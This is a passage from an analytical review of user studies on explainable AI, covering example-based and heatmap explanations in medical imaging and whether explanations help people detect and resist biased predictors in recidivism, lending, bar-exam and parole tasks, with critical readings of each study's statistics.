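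Another remedy is to show users examples from rival classes. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, gave 60 users five training images for each bird. Either all five came from the class the classifier had chosen, or one came from each of its five most likely classes. Showing rival classes raised users' accuracy from 54.6%, little better than guessing, to 64.6%, and made them less likely to accept wrong labels. Both conditions used five images, so the gain came from which images were shown.

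In the 2022 study, users of plain neighbours accepted 66.8% of wrong bird labels, which is high. *PCNN* also cites the study for this rate but gives it as 81.5%, which is the share of all labels those users accepted.

### Physicians with simulated advice

Doctors know more about their task than lay users judging birds. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes highlighting the regions that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, supposedly a past case that the system had found similar.

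| Physicians' accuracy | Boxed regions | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice. Wrong advice was much rarer, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers also measured *simple trust*, their term for how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. Boxes made physicians agree faster whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed this effect.

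Boxes had a large advantage for a fractured rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a past case. A box shows the physician where to check for a break, whereas an X-ray of someone else's broken rib does not show where this patient's fracture is. Physicians also saw the past case without a competing case beside it, the same arrangement that misled users judging birds.

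When the advice was wrong, physicians got about three quarters of the cases wrong with either kind of explanation. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind increased or reduced over-reliance. Real heatmaps might do less well, because radiologists drew the boxes in this experiment by hand and made them more precise when the system's stated confidence was high.

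Similar cases did better in a smaller experiment. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose strep throat from smartphone photographs, in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Each judged four patients with advice from a mock-up of an AI system. One group saw a chart of how much each of four signs, such as pus or redness, contributed to the advice. Another saw four past patients, two who resembled the current one and had the same diagnosis, and two with the opposite diagnosis. A third saw statistics on the system's accuracy.

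| | Sign contributions | Past patients | Accuracy statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the advice | 63% | 76% | 69% |
| Infected patients identified | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Healthy patients identified | 65% | 90% | 77% |

Showing clinicians past patients worked significantly better than showing them sign contributions, both for agreement and for identifying healthy patients, but not significantly better than showing them accuracy statistics. Some of the past patients had the opposite diagnosis, which may have helped clinicians see what an infected throat would have looked like.

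However, the advice was always right, so a clinician who accepted it without looking at the photograph would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether clinicians judged better or only deferred more, and it didn't test whether they could catch the system's errors. The comparison also used only two infected and two healthy patients.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong predictions

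The model *Proto-Caps* estimates how likely a lung nodule is to be cancerous. It first scores features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is, and bases its estimate on those scores. For each feature, it can also show a *prototype*, a real training image of a nodule with a similar score. Together, the scores and prototypes make a hybrid explanation.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, had six radiologists rate 36 nodules from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). Half of the model's predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw the prediction alone for a third of the nodules, with feature scores for another third, and with both scores and prototypes for the rest.

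Radiologists did best with the full explanation when the prediction was right, but did worse with it than with no explanation when the prediction was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the prediction was wrong. Radiologists also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when the explanation was fuller. They liked the explanations and described them as a second opinion.

The six radiologists made only 36 judgements of wrong predictions with each display. Each display was used with a different set of nodules, so the nodules may account for some of the difference between displays. The radiologists also saw only a single flat image instead of the full scan, which Gallée and colleagues think may have made them easier to influence.

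In *Proto-Caps*, a later paper on the model, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) call the explanations persuasive and suggest using them mainly during development and testing. In clinical practice, they would have the model intervene only when its output suggested that a radiologist had missed a cancer. They also argue that a mismatch between a nodule and its prototypes can warn a user that the prediction is wrong. This is plausible, but in their own test the prototypes seemed to have the opposite effect.

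The wrong advice in the chest X-ray and nodule experiments had no planted cause for doctors to find, unlike the advice from deliberately biased models in a trial described in the next section.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of clinicians and concluded that example-based explanations have a more robust effect on clinical decisions than heatmaps. But they count counterfactual images, which are not past cases, as examples. The study they call their strongest evidence compared these images with heatmaps, and its 118 participants were not experts.

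Their evidence against relying on heatmaps is more convincing. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement, and when the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, the change was mistaken 31% of the time. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, and two had mixed or null results.

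### When similar cases win

Similar cases seem to work when the user can see the difference that matters and knows what the right class looks like. Most people can see that a bird lacks a lorikeet's colours, but few know which markings separate two breeds of dog. The successful changes to the bird displays gave users what they lacked, with matched parts directing their attention to details and images of rival species showing them the alternatives. However, a user who knows the right class very well may not need similar cases at all.

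Examples can also show how well a model did on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that examples supported appropriate reliance better than feature-based explanations did, partly because they interfered less with people's own judgement. Examples also gave users a strong warning when the model had been wrong about those cases too. Users can get this warning only if the display includes the model's predictions for the examples.

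An explanation's type may matter less than whether users can check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and linked it to the verdict did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could mislead people. The paper suggests that evidence makes flawed reasoning easier to spot, but warns that selective quotation could still be very persuasive.

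Similar X-rays could help a radiologist catch a wrong prediction by the toy model without revealing that the model relies on the hospital tag, but they could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. The model labels the healthy patient with a tag and clear lungs as having pneumonia. The nearest cases from the predicted class are the nine pneumonia patients who also have a tag and clear lungs. A radiologist about to reject the prediction because the lungs are clear would see several patients with clear lungs who did have pneumonia, and might accept the prediction.

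Adding the nearest healthy patients would help. Four of them also have a tag and clear lungs, so the radiologist would see that such patients can be healthy. If the display included the model's labels, the radiologist would also see that the model had misclassified all four. But every X-ray on the screen would still have a tag, so nothing would draw attention to the tag. The radiologist would learn more from seeing patients with clear lungs and no tag, 36 out of 37 of whom are healthy. A search based on the model's own measure of similarity would be unlikely to return them, because a model that relies on the tag treats them as very different patients.

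## Whether users object to a biased predictor once they can see it

A radiologist who discovers that the toy X-ray model relies on a hospital tag must still decide whether the tag may legitimately affect a diagnosis, and whether to overrule the model when it calls a healthy patient with a tag sick. People may see that a model uses race and not object, or they may call the model unfair and follow its advice anyway. A study that measures only trust or perceived fairness, as Anik and Bunt's did for descriptions of training data, can't detect people who object to a model but still follow its advice.

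### What four kinds of explanation exposed

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared data-centric and model-centric explanations of the same biased model. It was a logistic regression that predicted whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The data are those behind COMPAS, a commercial risk score that, according to the news organisation ProPublica, often overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants. The model's predictors were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. Each of 160 online workers saw one style of explanation:

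| Style | What participants saw | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of each predictor | Model-centric, global |
| Demographic | For each category, such as an age group, the share of training cases with the predicted outcome | Data-centric, global |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction | Model-centric, local |
| Case-based | How many identical defendants in the training data had the predicted outcome | Data-centric, local |

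Some participants saw a model trained on the original data, in which being Black raised the predicted risk. Others saw a model trained on data adjusted to reduce the bias, which changed the coefficient for Black defendants from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant saw predictions for six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. The researchers chose two of the six defendants because changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

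Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one (p = 0.03), so they noticed the model-wide bias to some extent. No explanation style was clearly better than the others at exposing it. Participants also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair (p < 0.001), and here the style seemed to matter. The drop in ratings was largest with sensitivity explanations, and significantly larger than with influence explanations (p = 0.02). The drop also seemed larger with case-based explanations than with influence explanations, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

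Exposing unequal treatment therefore depended more on whether an explanation was local or global than on whether it showed the data or the model. Sensitivity explanations had an obvious advantage because they put the fault in words, telling users that if this man had been white, the software would have predicted that he would not reoffend.

The case-based result is harder to interpret. When race changes a prediction, the evidence is usually close to even, so the explanation shows that only about half of the identical defendants had the predicted outcome. One participant objected that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended. Someone could make this complaint about weak evidence without noticing race. Participants also tended to consider case-based explanations less fair in general, although this difference was not quite significant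 either.

Sensitivity explanations also have a weakness that the experiment could not reveal. They mention race only when changing it would reverse the prediction, which was true of 23 defendants in the test data, about 2%. A user who looked at six random defendants would have roughly a one in eight chance of seeing at least one of them. The explanations for the other defendants would not mention race, though the model used it in every prediction. An influence explanation shows every user how much weight the model gives race.

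Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any style was better than none.

### Disagreement about what is legitimate

About a third of participants (33.1%) considered it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, to use race in predicting crime. They did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. A sensitivity explanation that mentioned race significantly lowered the fairness ratings only of people who already thought using race was wrong, even though both groups received the same information.

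Judgements of legitimacy also depend on how the data are presented. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, asked people directly whether an algorithm should use particular predictors. They recruited 80 Americans online and analysed the answers of 75. Each person considered five displays for an algorithm that predicts reoffending and five for one that predicts loan default. Each predictor was age, something specific to the task (prior convictions or loan size), or something deliberately irrelevant (height or weight). Participants could view the data for different groups, such as men and women. Some read a text summary and others saw a scatterplot. For some participants, the display also separated people by outcome, such as whether they had repaid.

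Most participants rejected height and weight as predictors. This is an encouraging sign that users can detect misleading predictors, at least when someone names one and asks about it.

For the other predictors, the format affected whether people accepted them. People in the study accepted more predictors overall when they read text than when they saw scatterplots, but text made them more likely to accept some predictors and less likely to accept others. In the loan scenario with outcomes hidden, the study's statistical model implies that text multiplied the odds of accepting the loan's size by about 2.2 and the odds of accepting age by about 0.44. In the reoffending scenario, the same model implies that the format made almost no difference to the odds of accepting age, although the study could not establish that the two scenarios differed in this respect.

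Showing outcomes made people less willing to accept predictors of reoffending but had no such effect for loans. People who saw scatterplots separated by outcome were the least confident in their decisions, and several said they struggled to read the graphs. Women rated the predictors' fairness at 52.9 out of 100 on average, and men at 65.3. People with more education gave lower ratings.

Van Berkel and colleagues do not claim that either format leads to better judgements, since they don't consider any perception of fairness inherently right or wrong. Their results suggest that whoever designs a display has some influence over which predictors the public will accept. The results are less informative about biased predictors, because age was the only demographic predictor that participants assessed, while race and sex were used only to group the data. The loan records also contained no ages,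 so the researchers invented them by rescaling incomes to run from 18 to 86, which made "age" in effect a proxy for income.

### Objecting to bias and going along with it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured what people thought of a biased model and how they used its advice. The 350 American participants predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers added an invented gender to each, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid. Gender was therefore a biased predictor, but it did predict repayment. A model trained on these records learned to favour men.

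In the first phase, before anyone had mentioned fairness, each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each predictor had contributed to the prediction.

The researchers measured fairness by *demographic parity*, here the approval rate for women divided by the approval rate for men, counting a prediction of repayment as an approval. The model's parity was 40/60, or 0.67. A participant who followed the model except to approve one woman it had rejected would have approved three women and three men, for a parity of 1.

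For some participants, the profiles and the bar chart included gender. For others, they included the applicant's university instead, which could act as a proxy because some of the universities were women's colleges. These are the estimated effects of adding the bar chart, with significant effects starred:

| Effect of the bar chart | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
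| Women approved (percentage points) | −13* | −7* |
| Men approved (percentage points) | −4 | 0 |
| Parity | −0.13* | −0.10* |

When the chart showed gender, participants were much more likely to recognise the bias, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by about 33 percentage points. Yet their own decisions became more discriminatory. They approved fewer women, by about two approvals for every three participants.

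Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a model's predictions. Some comments support this, such as one from a participant who agreed that a man would repay because, according to the AI, men were more likely to do so. Others tried to ignore gender. This kind of chart makes that possible because its bars add up to the prediction, so a user can leave out the bar for gender and check whether the rest have a positive or negative total. However, some participants still accepted the rejection of women whose other bars had a positive total.

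The scoring may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model. A participant who saw a bar for gender and answered "neutral" rather than endorse a woman's rejection would therefore count as having rejected her.

### What a fact about the data added

Participants who saw the applicant's university approved fewer women when they had the bar chart, but they were no more likely to call the model unfair. Their comments suggest that they adopted the model's weights as their own opinions of the colleges. Without the chart, some relied on their own impressions, and one had never heard of the college. With the chart, one said that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, and others described mixed colleges as good.

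After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone about the bias. The model had approved 40% of the women and 60% of the men, which failed a rule in American anti-discrimination law that a disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some of the participants who saw universities also received a *correlation disclosure*, a data-centric explanation that charted how strongly each university was associated with women or men in the training data. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with an example about postcodes and race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

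These are the changes between the two phases for the model that used universities:

| Change after disclosure | Bar chart, bias only | Bar chart, bias and correlation | No bar chart, bias only | No bar chart, bias and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | −0.43* | −0.66* | −0.21 | −0.42* |
| Unfairness a reason to disagree (points) | +3 | +22* | +4 | +16* |
| Women approved (points) | +7* | +10* | +3 | +8 |
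| Parity | +0.10* | +0.16* | +0.04 | +0.06 |

The correlation disclosure mainly helped people say what was wrong. Among those with the bar chart, learning about the bias alone lowered the fairness rating but hardly changed the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing. Learning which colleges were women's colleges raised that share by 22 percentage points. Users can see from a bar that a college counted against an applicant, but they need the correlation to recognize this as bias against women.

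The extra effect on decisions was smaller. With the bar chart, approvals of women rose by 10 points with both disclosures and by 7 with the bias disclosure alone, but the researchers report no test of the difference. Without the bar chart, participants who received both disclosures recognised the bias but did not make significantly fairer decisions. They knew that women's colleges mattered but could not see how much a college had affected each applicant's prediction. This is probably the best evidence here that users need to see both the data and the model to deal with a proxy.

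But the disclosures did little more than undo the harm that the bar chart had done. Participants who ended up seeing both the chart and the disclosures had a parity only 0.03 higher than first-phase participants who had seen neither, and the difference was not significant. Goyal and colleagues did not find the combination effective for making decisions fairer, but they recommend it for helping people recognise indirect bias.

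Disclosure may not explain all of the change between phases. No group continued without any disclosure, and a questionnaire between the phases hinted at the bias by asking whether the system was fair across genders. Even with the full information, some participants could not remember which colleges were mixed, and one thought that an AI that discriminates probably has a good reason.

### Clinicians and models with obvious faults

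Experts might do better because they know which evidence is relevant, and American regulators have hoped that they would. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with a randomised trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in each patient. They assessed two patients unaided, three with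 predictions from an accurate model and three with predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions each model had used.

Unaided, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These are the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Predictions from | No heatmap | Heatmap |
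|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have recovered less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions. Without heatmaps, the biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy mainly by lowering their specificity, so they diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Adding heatmaps did little to correct this.

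Diagnostic accuracy can't show where the clinicians went wrong. Some may not have looked closely at the heatmap. Others may have seen the highlighted bones without realising that they stood for age, or thought it reasonable to take age into account. Others may have recognised a fault but not trusted their own diagnosis enough to reject the model's. Unlike the bars in the loan study, a heatmap also gives clinicians no way to discount the suspect evidence, so they can only decide how far to trust the whole prediction.

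The participants were not radiologists, and each saw only three patients with predictions from biased models, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Clinicians who worked with one biased model for months might become suspicious of it or get used to it.

### Displays that make an unfair model look fair

Users can object to a biased predictor only if the explanation mentions it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) showed domain experts different explanations of a single model that used race and gender. Only 10% of those whose explanation included race and gender trusted the model, while those whose explanation left them out were very likely to trust it. Trust depended mainly on whether those two predictors appeared, so a developer could get a discriminatory model approved by choosing an explanation that omitted them.

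Researchers call this *fairwashing*. It does not require false information, as Correll and colleagues showed with their model, which predicted that every Black male candidate would fail the bar exam. One group of participants saw accuracy figures, histograms of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates from the training data. They agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, who saw no histograms or similar candidates.

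The fullest display also raised trust in the model, with an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group that saw the least information. On a seven-point scale of fairness across races, that group's average rating was 3.9, and the average for each of the other two groups was 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups.

The accuracy figures were misleading because they lacked a comparison. The model was correct for 93.7% of candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been correct for 94.8%.

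Showing similar candidates hid the bias because the display gave their true exam results instead of the model's predictions. Suppose a Black man's three nearest neighbours in the data are two other Black men and a white man, all with similar grades. If the display showed the model's predictions for them, "fail", "fail" and "pass", next to the candidate's own "fail", race would be the obvious difference. But most candidates of every race passed the exam, so the true results might well be "pass", "pass" and "pass". The user couldn't learn from these how the model treats Black men. If 80% of Black men passed, for example, both Black neighbours would have passed in 64% of such displays.

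Showing the true results of similar candidates could still help a user catch a single wrong prediction. If three similar candidates passed, the user has good reason to doubt a prediction that this one will fail. If the display also showed the model's predictions for those candidates, the user could also see that the model predicts Black men will fail and that these predictions are usually wrong.

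The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra agreement came from the similar candidates, because nobody saw them without the histograms. The histograms covered all the candidate's attributes, so they could also have misled people into thinking that the model used grades and test scores, when it used only race and gender.

### Telling users how biased the model is

If people miss a bias or explain it away, a system could state it outright. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in a parole study. The 48 non-expert American participants included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had balanced the profiles so that neither race nor sex correlated with reoffending.

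Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI system's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's racial bias. A dashed line on the chart marked the overall size and direction of the bias, and horizontal bars showed how much each predictor contributed to it.

Daish and colleagues measured fairness by the difference between each participant's accuracy on Black and on white parole candidates, regardless of which was higher. They did the same for men and women. The average differences shrank across the three conditions, and they concluded that the charts had made decisions fairer. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and agreement with the AI system hardly changed.

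However, the number of decisions differed between conditions, and this could explain most of the result. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. With only four Black and four white candidates, even a completely unbiased person will often be right about more of one group than the other by luck. Such differences shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last row of this table gives the average gap to expect from unbiased participants who have a 60% chance of being right about every candidate:

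| Average gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white candidates | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Men and women | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Unbiased participants, by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gap between men and women fell by 13 points and the gap between Black and white candidates by 16, but chance alone would produce a fall of 13 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found that the variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They ignored the direction of each gap so that opposite biases in different participants would not cancel out. That is a reasonable aim, but it also stops random differences from cancelling. Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would have avoided the problem.

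The researchers also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% for participants working alone to 63% with charts. The 45% is odd because, when half of the candidates reoffend and participants judge 60% of them correctly, more than half of all denials must be correct. The average may be low because participants made only eight decisions each, and some rarely or never denied parole.

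The charts were also simulated with a random-number generator, and the recommendations were equally balanced for every group, so participants had no real bias to correct. Any effect the charts had probably came from reminding participants to be fair. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias on a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system harder to use with the charts, and its average usability score was 65, compared with 76 for working alone.

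The researchers do propose a way to produce such charts for a real model, and it could help with proxies. The software calculates a fairness score S, such as the difference between two groups' error rates. It then shuffles the values of one predictor among the people in the data, recalculates the score, and repeats this K times. The predictor's contribution to the bias is

contribution = S − (1/K) Σₖ Sₖ,

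where Sₖ is the score after the k-th shuffle. If the bias disappears when the software shuffles a predictor, the model was discriminating through that predictor.

In the toy X-ray data, suppose the hospital with tags treats only Black patients and the other hospital only white patients. The model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in all five healthy Black patients and in none of the 45 healthy white patients, a gap of 100 percentage points. Shuffling the tags gives every patient an even chance of having one, so on average half of the healthy patients in each group receive a false diagnosis and the gap falls to zero. The tag therefore contributes 100 points to the gap. The opacities contribute zero, because the model diagnoses from the tag alone and shuffling them changes no diagnoses.

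A radiologist who saw these two bars would know that the tag caused the racial gap, which an attribution of +2.20 does not show. The software can draw the bars only if the hospitals have recorded each patient's race.
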